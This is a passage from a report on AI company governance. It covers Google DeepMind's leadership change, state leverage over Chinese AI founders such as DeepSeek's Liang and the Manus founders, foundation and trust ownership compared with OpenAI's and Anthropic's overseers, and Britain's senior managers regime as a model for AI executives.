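The merger ended DeepMind's separate existence but gave Hassabis more people, more computing power and control of Google's main AI models. He moved researchers onto shared code with defined goals, a "strike team" method from his years in video games, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). Within two and a half years, Google's Gemini models outranked OpenAI's on benchmarks. Mallaby also regards the sale as a financial success. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing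 race* (2026) argues that the sale gave the lab a rich parent company, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still scrambling for money.

That success made a future split even less likely. In 2020 the two sides could still discuss which code they would share. After the merger, DeepMind's researchers were building Google's main AI product alongside former Brain staff, and DeepMind was no longer a distinct lab that could be separated from Google.

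### The change of chief in 2026

On August 5, 2026, Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and become its chairman, as well as Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Kavukcuoglu also runs the Gemini app and the teams that work with outside developers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. He is therefore responsible for both frontier research and releasing products.

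Whether Hassabis left voluntarily is disputed. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* relays a report by Semafor that nobody forced him out. He had handed over daily operations about a year earlier because he found management unfulfilling. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) cites an engineer who said that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from him. Both accounts may be true, since he would have had little reason to resist losing management duties he disliked. Google was also under pressure because Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target and the lab had lost the Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

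Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that several engineers said they feared the old firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this, saying that London remains central and the lab keeps its research autonomy. That autonomy now depends on Google keeping its word. Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai rather than to Hassabis, and chairing a unit of a company does not carry the legal powers of chairing a company's board.

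### Bargaining before the sale

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power in the weeks before they signed in 2014, when they could still have gone to Facebook or stayed independent. In its early deal with OpenAI, Microsoft accepted a cap on its returns and a licence that excluded AGI, terms close to those Google refused DeepMind two years later. Microsoft did not own OpenAI, so it needed the lab's consent to get any deal, whereas Google already owned DeepMind and could keep full ownership by rejecting its plan.

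A founder who wins a concession before the first deal still has to defend it in each later one. OpenAI gave up both its profit caps and the AGI exclusion in 2025, when it needed far more capital. Such a concession is easier to defend if an outsider has to agree to any change.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, gained independence in 2026 by leaving to found Discovery Loop with three colleagues. The new company is a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research, with Alphabet as a founding investor and supplier of computing power. According to Nolan, Dean told The New York Times that working outside a public company left room for decisions not purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had wanted much the same freedom, but Alphabet could grant it more easily to Dean because he was starting a new company rather than asking for an existing one back. He will still depend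 on Alphabet's computers.

Hassabis has turned to government for the outside check he could not get from Google. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body with a majority of independent board members, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, developers would have to pass them to sell their models in the United States. Google would then have to comply regardless of who ran DeepMind.

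## Do party committees and state shares check the founders of Chinese AI companies?

Party committees and golden shares, the instruments that foreign critics mention most, have had little visible effect on who runs a Chinese AI developer. Chinese officials have other strong powers over AI founders. In April 2026 they made Meta give up its purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and they didn't need a share or a board seat to do it.

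### What a party committee can do

A party committee is a Communist Party body inside a company. Article 18 of China's Company Law, in the version in force since July 2024, provides for party organisations in companies and requires companies to support their activities. The party's constitution calls for an organisation wherever at least three full members work. By the party's own count, about 73% of private companies had a party organisation at the end of 2017, so we can infer little about a particular company from the fact that it has one.

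In a state-owned company, the party organisation discusses major decisions before the board makes them. It has a weaker role in a private company, where the party constitution requires it to promote party policy, supervise compliance with the law and lead the trade union. It cannot elect directors or dismiss the chief executive.

A party committee's influence depends largely on its members and on how much managers fear the officials outside. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot, has had a party secretary who was also its editor-in-chief. In April 2018 regulators ordered the company to close a popular joke-sharing app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised within a day and promised to strengthen party work, give the editor-in-chief more authority and expand the team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The party's position inside ByteDance probably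 improved, but Zhang acted because of the regulators' order.

### The ByteDance stake

Chinese officials call golden shares "special management shares". In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1% of a company, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times (2023). In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, ordered online news providers to adopt the system, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares*. These shares are mainly a tool for controlling media, unlike the veto shares that foundations in other countries hold to protect a company's purpose.

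On April 30, 2021, the state-owned company WangTouZhongWen registered a 1% stake in Beijing ByteDance Technology, a ByteDance subsidiary. BNN Bloomberg (2021) identified WangTouZhongWen's three owners as an investment fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national broadcaster China Media Group and the investment arm of Beijing's city government. The stake cost 2 million yuan, about $309,000, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price valued the whole subsidiary at only about $31 million, although ByteDance was then the world's most valuable private technology company. The buyers were evidently paying for rights rather than making an ordinary investment.

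The stake let them name one of the subsidiary's three directors. They chose Wu Shugang, a party official who also worked at the CAC, according to Business Insider. The other two directors could outvote him, but he would learn about the business from the inside. Those two also had a reason to listen to him, because his colleagues at the CAC regulated Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the news app Toutiao. The subsidiary held licences for both products, Yang and Goh (2021) reported.

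The state did not buy into ByteDance's parent company, which also owns TikTok and the other overseas businesses, so Wu had no vote on who ran the group. In 2023 a member of Congress asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, whether the party had a golden share in ByteDance with control over a board seat. He said it did not, and that the party had no voting rights in the company. His answer was accurate about the parent but left out the Chinese subsidiary.

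Similar deals at other companies also involved subsidiaries that handle media. The table combines corporate records with press reports.

| Company | Subsidiary | State investor | Board seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo, April 2020 | Weiming | WangTouTongDa | One of three |
| ByteDance, April 2021 | Beijing ByteDance Technology | A company owned by three state bodies | One of three |
| Alibaba, January 2023 | Guangzhou Lujiao, a digital media business | A vehicle backed by the CAC and state firms including China Mobile | One new director, who shares his name with a CAC official |
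| Tencent, under discussion in January 2023 | One of its main operating businesses in China | Tencent wanted an investor from its home city, Shenzhen | Not settled |

The NZ Herald, citing people familiar with the Alibaba deal, reported that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb. Tencent's request suggests that companies can sometimes bargain over which part of the government oversees them. A city government that depends on Tencent for jobs and taxes might be a more lenient shareholder than the national internet regulator.

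None of these deals is known to give the state a say over training or releasing AI models. But outsiders could have missed one that does, because Chinese company records do not label golden shares and the stake need not be exactly 1%, according to Sayari (2026), which sells corporate data. Researchers have to infer golden shares from clues such as a small state holding and the sudden appointment of an unfamiliar director.

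### Who controls the Chinese AI developers?

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has very secure control of the company. DeepSeek's main company had five registered shareholders after a change on November 17, 2026, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). Liang directly held 25.6%, and a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held 49.7%. Two other partnerships, which pool outside investors' money, held 17.3% and 7.0%. The state's national AI investment fund held the remaining 0.39%.

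IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports that Liang's direct and indirect holdings came to about 67%, which implies that he owns most of Ningbo Cheng'en. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports that he also owns 99% of the company that manages both of the outside investors' partnerships, so his voting power is probably even greater. If he also directs Ningbo Cheng'en's votes, he controls 99.6% of the total, more than Musk has at SpaceX.

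The state fund got better terms than other investors in DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, in June 2026. It invested 1 billion yuan directly and received voting rights, while the others had to invest through Liang's partnership, received no votes, and could not sell for five years (陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*, relaying a report by The Information). Liang supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan himself. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that this was meant to let him keep steering the company. The state fund has far too few votes to block anything, and the published terms mention no board seat or veto for it.

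State investors supplied 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan in DeepSeek's second round, up from 2% in the first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Since the new shares made up about 17.4% of DeepSeek, state investors bought nearly 5% of the company in that round. Almost all of that stake is in a partnership that Liang's company manages. Some investors asked for better terms and found almost no room to negotiate, and at least one state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure (杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*). Without votes, a 5% stake gives the state less formal power than the CAC got at ByteDance's subsidiary for 2 million yuan.

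Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is private and has not published how much voting power its founder, Yang Zhilin, and its investors each hold. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of the company for roughly $800 million, and later fundraising has presumably diluted that stake.

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so more is public about them. Zhipu's founders and the entities acting with them held about a third of the votes before the listing and somewhat less afterwards. Hong Kong's rules treat anyone with at least 30% as a controlling shareholder, but a founder group of that size could still lose a vote if most other shareholders voted against it. Investment arms of several Chinese cities, including Hangzhou and Shanghai, put money into Zhipu in 2025. None of them is known to hold a golden share.

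MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has shares with extra votes. Hong Kong allows such shares up to ten votes each, but only while the holder remains a director, and limits them to one vote each on matters such as changing the company's constitution or appointing independent directors. These limits are stricter than those American founders face. The largest outside shareholder before the listing was Alibaba, not a state fund, with about 14%.

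Alibaba develops its Qwen models within the group, so the group's board controls them. The Alibaba Partnership, a body of senior managers who elect new partners themselves, has the right to nominate a majority of the directors. If shareholders reject a nominee, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Removing this right takes 95% of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting. The partnership therefore gives managers considerable power over the directors who supervise them. The state's director at Guangzhou Lujiao has no role in choosing Alibaba's directors.

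### Power without shares

Chinese officials can pressure founders through the approvals their companies need. Since August 2023, public generative AI services that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC can thus keep a chatbot off the market even if it has no ally on the developer's board. In September 2026 it was also investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude model, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

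Officials can also check founders when their companies seek a stock market listing. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled the payments company Ant Group, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Regulators summoned him on November 2, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. For the next two years Ant was under pressure to restructure, and in January 2023 it announced new voting arrangements that cut Ma's votes from more than 50% to about 6%. Regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending, so the speech may not have been the main cause. Still, Ma lost majority control without officials outvoting him. 刘 relays market reports that DeepSeek plans to file for a Shanghai listing around the end of 2026, so it could soon face a similar test.

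The Manus case shows how Chinese officials can act against founders who try to move their company abroad. Manus moved from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for about $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened a review because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026). In March 2026, China's economic planning agency summoned two Manus founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

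On April 27 the agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) calls this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the review rules that took effect in 2021. China's Foreign Investment Law makes such decisions final, so the founders had no ordinary route of appeal. By August, Manus was preparing to operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

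Officials then tightened travel rules for other AI founders. Some leading AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed permission to go abroad. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the restrictions had spread to founders of well-known start-ups and, in some cases, to their spouses and children (黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*). The restrictions are not a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families they cover. But new exit rules, in force since September 15, let officials stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules and may have endangered China's industrial or technological security. A founder who might otherwise threaten to take the staff and start again overseas loses that bargaining power.

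### Restraint, alignment or a show of loyalty?

Some observers regard golden shares as a genuine restraint. The reported purpose of the Alibaba stake supports them, as does The Information's observation that the ByteDance stake gave Beijing more insight into the company. Sayari writes that the government has used the system to control and influence technology companies involved in media. But the shares may also align the two sides by giving the company a smoother relationship with its regulator and the state a company that helps with its plans. Others doubt that the shares do much more than show loyalty. The Standard's *Chinese govt to take golden shares in tech giants Alibaba and Tencent* notes only that the structure "in theory" allows officials to influence important decisions.

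Board votes offer little help in choosing between these views. No public record shows a state-appointed director defeating a founder, but a founder who expects to lose may give way before any vote. Cases in which officials and founders openly wanted different things are better evidence. At Ant and Manus, officials got their way through regulators, an exchange and border controls. Officials also let Liang raise billions from state investors while keeping nearly all the votes. If they had thought shares were the best way to control DeepSeek, they would probably have insisted on more.

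State shares may still matter for content, where a director can object every week without starting a public fight. Party committees could serve a similar purpose, though outsiders know very little about what they do inside AI start-ups. The state's informal tools are much stronger checks on decisions to sell a company, move it abroad or challenge a regulator.

These tools are a check on founders, but they mainly protect the party's interests. Dylan Loh, a political scientist at Nanyang Technological University, read the Manus order as a signal that Beijing would stop talent, technology, data and capital from leaking abroad (NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026)). Stopping those leaks doesn't require developers to train their models more carefully. Officials could use the same powers to halt a dangerous training run, probably faster than California could get a court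 order. But users and bystanders have no reliable way to make officials act, and if officials act for bad reasons, a founder has little chance of overturning their decision.

Limiting a founder in this way moves power to the party, which no independent court or contested election can remove. It also does little to slow development when the founder and the party both want it. According to Jiang, Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek was interested only in work that would make its models more intelligent. Chinese leaders also want strong domestic AI, so they have little reason to stop him.

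## Can a foundation or trust keep a company to its purpose for decades?

Foundations with no owners of their own have controlled some large European companies for generations. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since 1882, while the OpenAI Foundation's present powers date from October 2025. The European foundations have a good record of keeping companies independent and profitable. There is much less evidence on whether they can hold a company to its purpose when doing so costs it money, which the bodies overseeing OpenAI and Anthropic may have to do.

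### How an industrial foundation works

An industrial foundation is a self-governing nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in a business. A founder usually creates one late in life, instead of leaving the company to heirs or selling it. Under Danish law the founder cannot take the shares back. The foundation's board generally chooses its own successors, so neither investors nor a hostile bidder can remove it. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, and that their directors receive fixed fees averaging a little over $13,000 a year.

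The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, through a wholly owned holding company, Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings has 28.1% of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77.3% of the votes because the company has dual-class stock. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which carry ten votes each, while the listed B shares carry one, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*.

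Under its charter, the Novo Nordisk Foundation aims to provide a stable basis for its companies' business and research and to support scientific and humanitarian causes. The foundation may never sell its shares in Novo Holdings. Its directors must also stop Novo Holdings from selling its A shares in Novo Nordisk, and block any share issue that would end the foundation's majority in Novo Holdings.

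Denmark also has a public supervisor for these foundations, the Danish Business Authority, which checks that they follow the law and their own charters. Hansmann and Thomsen explain that it cannot intervene in business decisions and can replace directors only for gross violations, which do not include poor management. They knew of only one recent case, involving a foundation set up to evade creditors. Private parties generally cannot sue over mismanagement either, so almost no one can hold a Danish foundation's board to account for bad judgment.

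### How the foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board

In 2025 Novo Nordisk's share price slumped as the company fell behind its rival Eli Lilly. Under pressure from the foundation, the company replaced its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, in August. The board then wanted to add a few members with new skills and keep some continuity, but the foundation wanted a more extensive change to the board's membership, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*.

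The directors gave way to the foundation on October 21. In a statement quoted in pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk's chairman quits amid Foundation row*, their chairman, Helge Lund, said the board had considered the foundation's "control of the majority of votes" before calling a shareholders' meeting. Lund and six other directors left at that meeting on November 14 (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Kasim Kutay, who runs Novo Holdings, was the only shareholder-elected director who stayed. Employees elect the remaining members, and the foundation has no say over them.

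The change took 24 days, and it lasted. Lund's board could not outvote the foundation, and the foundation had a new chairman ready in Lars Rebien Sørensen, its own chair and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk. OpenAI's board had no such successor in 2023. Novo Nordisk was also profitable, and its staff were not threatening to follow their old leaders to a rival. The foundation's preparation was still imperfect, as one candidate dropped out before the meeting and the foundation left further nominations to the following spring.

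The foundation had to suspend its own rules to install Sørensen. Its governance principles call for an independent chair at Novo Nordisk and forbid anyone to serve on both the foundation's board and the company's. The Novo Nordisk Foundation justifies the exceptions in *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions* by the need for experienced leadership. Sørensen was still chairing both boards in March 2026, and the plan was for him to stay at the company for two or three years. The overseer took over the company's board, which is the reverse of leadership capture. But until he leaves the company, Sørensen will lead the foundation's supervision of Novo Nordisk while chairing the board it supervises.

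The episode shows that a foundation can remove directors who disagree with it. But the foundation acted because the company was losing ground commercially, and the other shareholders largely shared its interest in a recovery. The foundation did not have to choose between the company's success and the public's safety.

### Steward-ownership and the veto share

Steward-ownership is a newer and looser family of arrangements with a similar aim. Voting rights stay with people who are active in the company or close to its mission, and they cannot sell them for personal gain or pass them to heirs as ordinary property. Investors may receive dividends but have little or no control.

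In one version, an outside foundation holds a golden share, often 1% of the votes, with a veto over any sale of the company or change to its purpose. The Berlin search engine Ecosia uses this model. Its managers run the business, and the foundation acts only if they try to undo the arrangement. Such a foundation therefore needs little money and few staff.

Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, uses a trust instead. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, announced that a specially designed trust and a nonprofit would own the company (*Set It in Stone*, 2024). The trust holds all the voting shares, about 2% of the total, and the nonprofit holds the rest and receives the profits that Patagonia does not reinvest. Triodos Bank's *Characteristics of steward-ownership* notes that EU countries have no dedicated legal form for steward-owned companies, so founders have to combine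 existing ones.

At a frontier developer, a veto share could stop the founders from selling to a larger company or deleting the stated mission. It would not stop a reckless training run, which requires neither a sale nor a change of purpose. It might even make leadership capture easier. If only the people who run the company have votes, investors can no longer remove them, and neither can the veto holder.

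### Do foundation-owned companies last longer and perform better?

The best evidence on survival comes from *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), which followed 394 Danish foundation-owned firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. It estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned firms survive beyond 40 years, against 10% of other firms. The foundation-owned firms also borrowed less. Equity financed 52% of their assets, against 42% at the other firms, and the gap was about 11 percentage points after adjusting for size, profit and industry.

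Some of the survival gap arises because the researchers counted a company that disappeared in a merger or takeover as not surviving, and a foundation is much less likely to agree to a takeover. The result is good evidence that foundations keep companies independent, but weaker evidence that they make companies healthier. The advantage is also smaller when foundation-owned companies are compared with family firms, which were not more likely to close or be taken over to a statistically significant degree.

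*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compares foundation-owned companies with other listed companies around the world from 2001 to 2020. Its main sample had 296 firms, 97 of them foundation-owned. Annual return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher at the foundation-owned firms than at comparable ones. Several industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's, helped pay for the research. This funding is no reason to dismiss the figures, but researchers without it should try to reproduce them. Schröder and Thomsen conclude only that foundation ownership is financially competitive, not that it is superior.

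Hansmann and Thomsen asked which foundations do best, a more useful question for anyone designing an overseer. They studied 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and scored each foundation's distance from its company. A foundation got points for having a mostly separate board, its own address, other companies to look after, outside shareholders alongside it and a general charitable purpose. The average return on assets was 5%, and each extra point was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher.

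Companies earned 6.4% on their assets when no more than two people sat on both the foundation's board and the company's, against 3.8% when the overlap was larger. Returns were highest when at least one person, but no more than a quarter of the foundation's board, also sat on the company's board, perhaps because a foundation with no one inside the company knows too little about it. Chief executives also changed more often under more distant foundations. Each extra point of distance multiplied the odds of a change in a given year by about 1.6, and the link appeared stronger when profits were poor.

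These are correlations. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at changes within each company over time, though that test was weak because the foundations' structures hardly changed in five years. A profitable company can also more easily afford a separate office and outside directors for its foundation. But the scores of 84 foundations in 1998 predicted their companies' profits in 2003–2008, while high profits in 1998 did not lead to higher scores later. This makes it more likely that the correlation exists at least partly because distance improves results.

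### The problem of selection

Founders seldom create a foundation to preserve a failing company. Many Danish companies came under foundation ownership about 30 years after they started, when the founder retired or died, so businesses that collapsed early were never counted as foundation-owned. This alone would make foundation ownership appear to help companies survive.

Thomsen and colleagues partly answered the objection by looking only at companies that had survived to age 30. By 60, about 80% of the ordinary firms had gone, but only 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This excludes early failures, but founders who chose a foundation may still have built steadier companies to begin with. The researchers accept that this selection probably explains part of their results.

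Hansmann and Thomsen reply that half of the companies they studied had been under foundation ownership for more than five decades, long enough for a founder's head start to fade. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't account for a second kind of selection. Foreign buyers often acquire Denmark's most profitable ordinary companies, which then drop out of Danish comparisons, while foundations usually refuse to sell. The ordinary companies that remain may therefore be weaker, as a group, than the original set.

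The studies suggest that foundation ownership does not ruin a good company. This is surprising because economists would expect directors with secure seats and no stake in the profits to let standards slip. The studies don't show that a foundation would rescue a bad company or steady an unstable one.

### When the guardians failed

Denmark's savings banks are a useful warning because no founder chose their foundations. A 1988 law let savings associations convert into listed companies under a foundation's control. Of the 17 that converted, six survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations' directors. Until 2011, the law required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board too.

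In 2002 the Hershey Trust nearly sold the company it was supposed to look after. The trust supports a school in Hershey, Pennsylvania, for children from poor families. It held about 77% of the votes in the Hershey Company, the chocolate maker, and more than half of its wealth was in the company's stock. In July its trustees said they were exploring a sale, and Hershey's share price rose by about 25%. Residents and employees protested, and Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court, where a judge temporarily blocked a sale. In September the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley.

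Whether this was a failure depends on which purpose counts. A sale would have spread the school's investments and probably left it richer, so the trustees could argue that they were serving the children. The attorney general, who was running for governor, was defending a town and its jobs. Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick studied the share price and concluded that stopping the sale cost shareholders and the school money. Hansmann and Thomsen object that this was one incident, and that Hershey's shares comfortably outperformed both its industry and the wider market over the surrounding four years. Either way, the trust kept control because an outsider intervened. A charter like Novo Nordisk's would have ruled out the sale.

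When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the agreement created an independent board to protect the ice-cream maker's social mission and brand. The board had rights but almost no votes, and Unilever kept control of finance and operations. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company the next year, and sales in the territory continued. The board sued and settled, then sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing it over Gaza. In 2025 it alleged that Unilever had removed the brand's chief executive without the consultation the agreement required.

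Unilever separated its ice-cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum soon introduced a nine-year limit on service that made the chair and two other members of Ben & Jerry's independent board ineligible. The board's members had a contract, public support and a willingness to go to court, but they could not choose who ran the company or, in the end, be sure of choosing who sat on the board.

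### The bodies above OpenAI and Anthropic

The table sets the Novo Nordisk Foundation beside the two American bodies, as of the latest public information in December 2026.

| | Novo Nordisk Foundation | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity held | 28.1%, through Novo Holdings | About 26% in October 2025 | None |
| Outside supervisor | The Danish Business Authority | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | None; the company and some shareholders can sue |
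| Power to dismiss | Can replace every director except those whom employees elect | Can replace the company's directors | Can replace four of seven directors, perhaps subject to an employee vote |
| Overlap of people | The same chair, as a temporary exception | Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors | No trustee is a director |
| Need for outside capital | Low, because the company pays dividends | Very high | Very high |
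| Freedom to give up control | The charter forbids it | The Foundation's board may do so after notifying California | The trust's consent is needed to convert its share, but shareholders may have other ways to change the trust |

Eldar and Ørberg, two scholars of nonprofit control, argue that OpenAI's revised structure increasingly resembles a European enterprise foundation, according to Copenhagen Business School. The closest similarity is financial, since both foundations own about a quarter of a business and can give the proceeds to charity. They differ most in who sits on their boards. OpenAI's two boards overlap far more than the level at which Danish companies did best, and the overlap is closer to what Denmark once required of its savings banks.

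Anthropic's trust has the opposite problem. Its complete separation protects the trustees from management's influence, but none of them sits on the company's board, and Danish companies with no overlap between foundation and company boards did worse than those with a little. The trust also owns nothing, so it loses no money when a model is delayed, which is an advantage over both foundations when caution is expensive. But it has no dividends to pay for staff or a long lawsuit.

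### From breweries to AI developers

The biggest difference between frontier developers and typical foundation-owned companies is their need for outside capital. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their own growth, and in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, foundation-owned firms have increased their sales more slowly than similar companies. Frontier developers cannot fund their growth from profits, and one that grew slowly might lose its place at the frontier to a less careful rival.

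Raising money need not weaken an overseer's votes. Novo Nordisk could triple the number of its B shares, and the foundation's A shares would still carry a majority. The special shares held by the overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic are even harder to dilute. The danger is that a company will make concessions to investors, as OpenAI did when it gave up its profit caps to raise more capital. A company that can fund itself seldom has to make such concessions.

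The Danish studies also measure profit and survival, which are usually what Danish founders wanted. The charter of the paint company Hempel's foundation is typical in putting the continued development of the business first and charity second. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* offers some evidence about wider aims, reporting that foundation-owned companies in 28 countries scored 7.7 to 8.3 points higher on environmental and social measures. But a company can score well on pollution or working conditions and still make healthy profits. None of these studies tests whether a foundation would make its company give up a leading product to protect strangers.

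The finding on overlapping boards probably applies best to AI companies. It concerns how people judge their own colleagues, and there is no obvious reason why AI directors would do this better than a brewery's directors. Evidence from the drug industry is also somewhat encouraging. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation ownership had a larger advantage in life sciences, where customers struggle to judge quality. Owners who cannot keep the profits have less reason to exploit that difficulty, and AI customers often find quality just as hard to judge. But drug companies must also satisfy a public regulator before they can sell a new medicine, so the Novo Nordisk Foundation has never been the only check on whether its company's products are safe.

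## Should senior AI executives answer personally to a regulator?

A British bank must get a regulator's approval before it appoints a chief executive, and a regulator can later fine that person or ban them from senior posts. A similar power over AI developers could apply even to a founder whom the board cannot dismiss. But the British regulators have almost never refused a candidate and rarely punish anyone, and no major AI law yet copies their approach.

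### How the British regime works

In the 2008 financial crisis, several British banks needed rescuing, but regulators struggled to hold their leaders responsible. Committees had approved most of the important decisions, so each executive could blame the others. A parliamentary commission called this an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality*. Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms.

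Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound.

Before a firm appoints a chief executive, finance chief or head of risk, it checks that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound (the fit-and-proper test). It then asks the regulator for approval. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the manager will answer for.

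Once in post, the manager has a "duty of responsibility". If the firm breaks the rules in a part of the business the manager runs, the regulator can act against the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* explains that the test is what a reasonable manager with the same role, responsibilities and knowledge would have done. The regulator has to prove the failure. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped that rule before it took effect.

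The penalties include fines and bans. A senior banker whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can also go to prison for up to seven years, though nobody is known to have been convicted. Firms themselves must certify each year that less senior staff in certain risky jobs are fit and proper.

### Thousands of approvals, few penalties

The PRA received 6,323 applications for senior posts between March 2016 and March 2021 and refused none, according to the Bank of England (2021). The FCA refused three, all in 2020. Those figures probably understate the effect of the approval process, because firms and candidates withdrew 1,101 applications to the FCA from 2016 to 2020. Some presumably withdrew because they expected a refusal, while others may just have changed their plans.

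Most applicants get a fairly light check. The PRA interviewed about 5% of them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*. The FCA decided 1,366 applications in one quarter of 2025, half of them within 28 days (FCA's *Authorisations operating service metrics 2025/26 Q2*). An AI regulator could examine each candidate much more closely, since the frontier developers have perhaps a few dozen comparable posts between them.

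Enforcement has been rare too. The FCA opened 68 investigations of senior managers from 2017 to 2024 and issued only two final notices, according to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024) obtained figures showing that the FCA had closed 28 such cases without action since 2022 and acted in two. The FCA's chair admitted to a House of Lords committee that it had been investigating nearly every case that came in.

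The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the regulators think the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. That may be right, since a manager whose name is on a document has a reason to be careful. But a low number of fines could also mean that the regime fails to catch misconduct.

The fine against Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, is one of the few penalties for poor management and the closest to what an AI executive might face. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts for days or weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. TSB itself paid £48.65 million in fines.

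### The Jes Staley case

Jes Staley was chief executive of Barclays from 2015 to 2021. In 2019 the FCA asked the bank about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. Barclays replied, in a letter Staley had approved, that the two men did not have a close relationship and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank.

Both statements were misleading, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). The FCA obtained hundreds of emails, in which Staley called Epstein one of his "most cherished" friends. The two had been in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in finance. According to the barristers' chambers Outer Temple, the FCA found that he had broken rules on integrity, openness with regulators and disclosing what they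 would expect to know.

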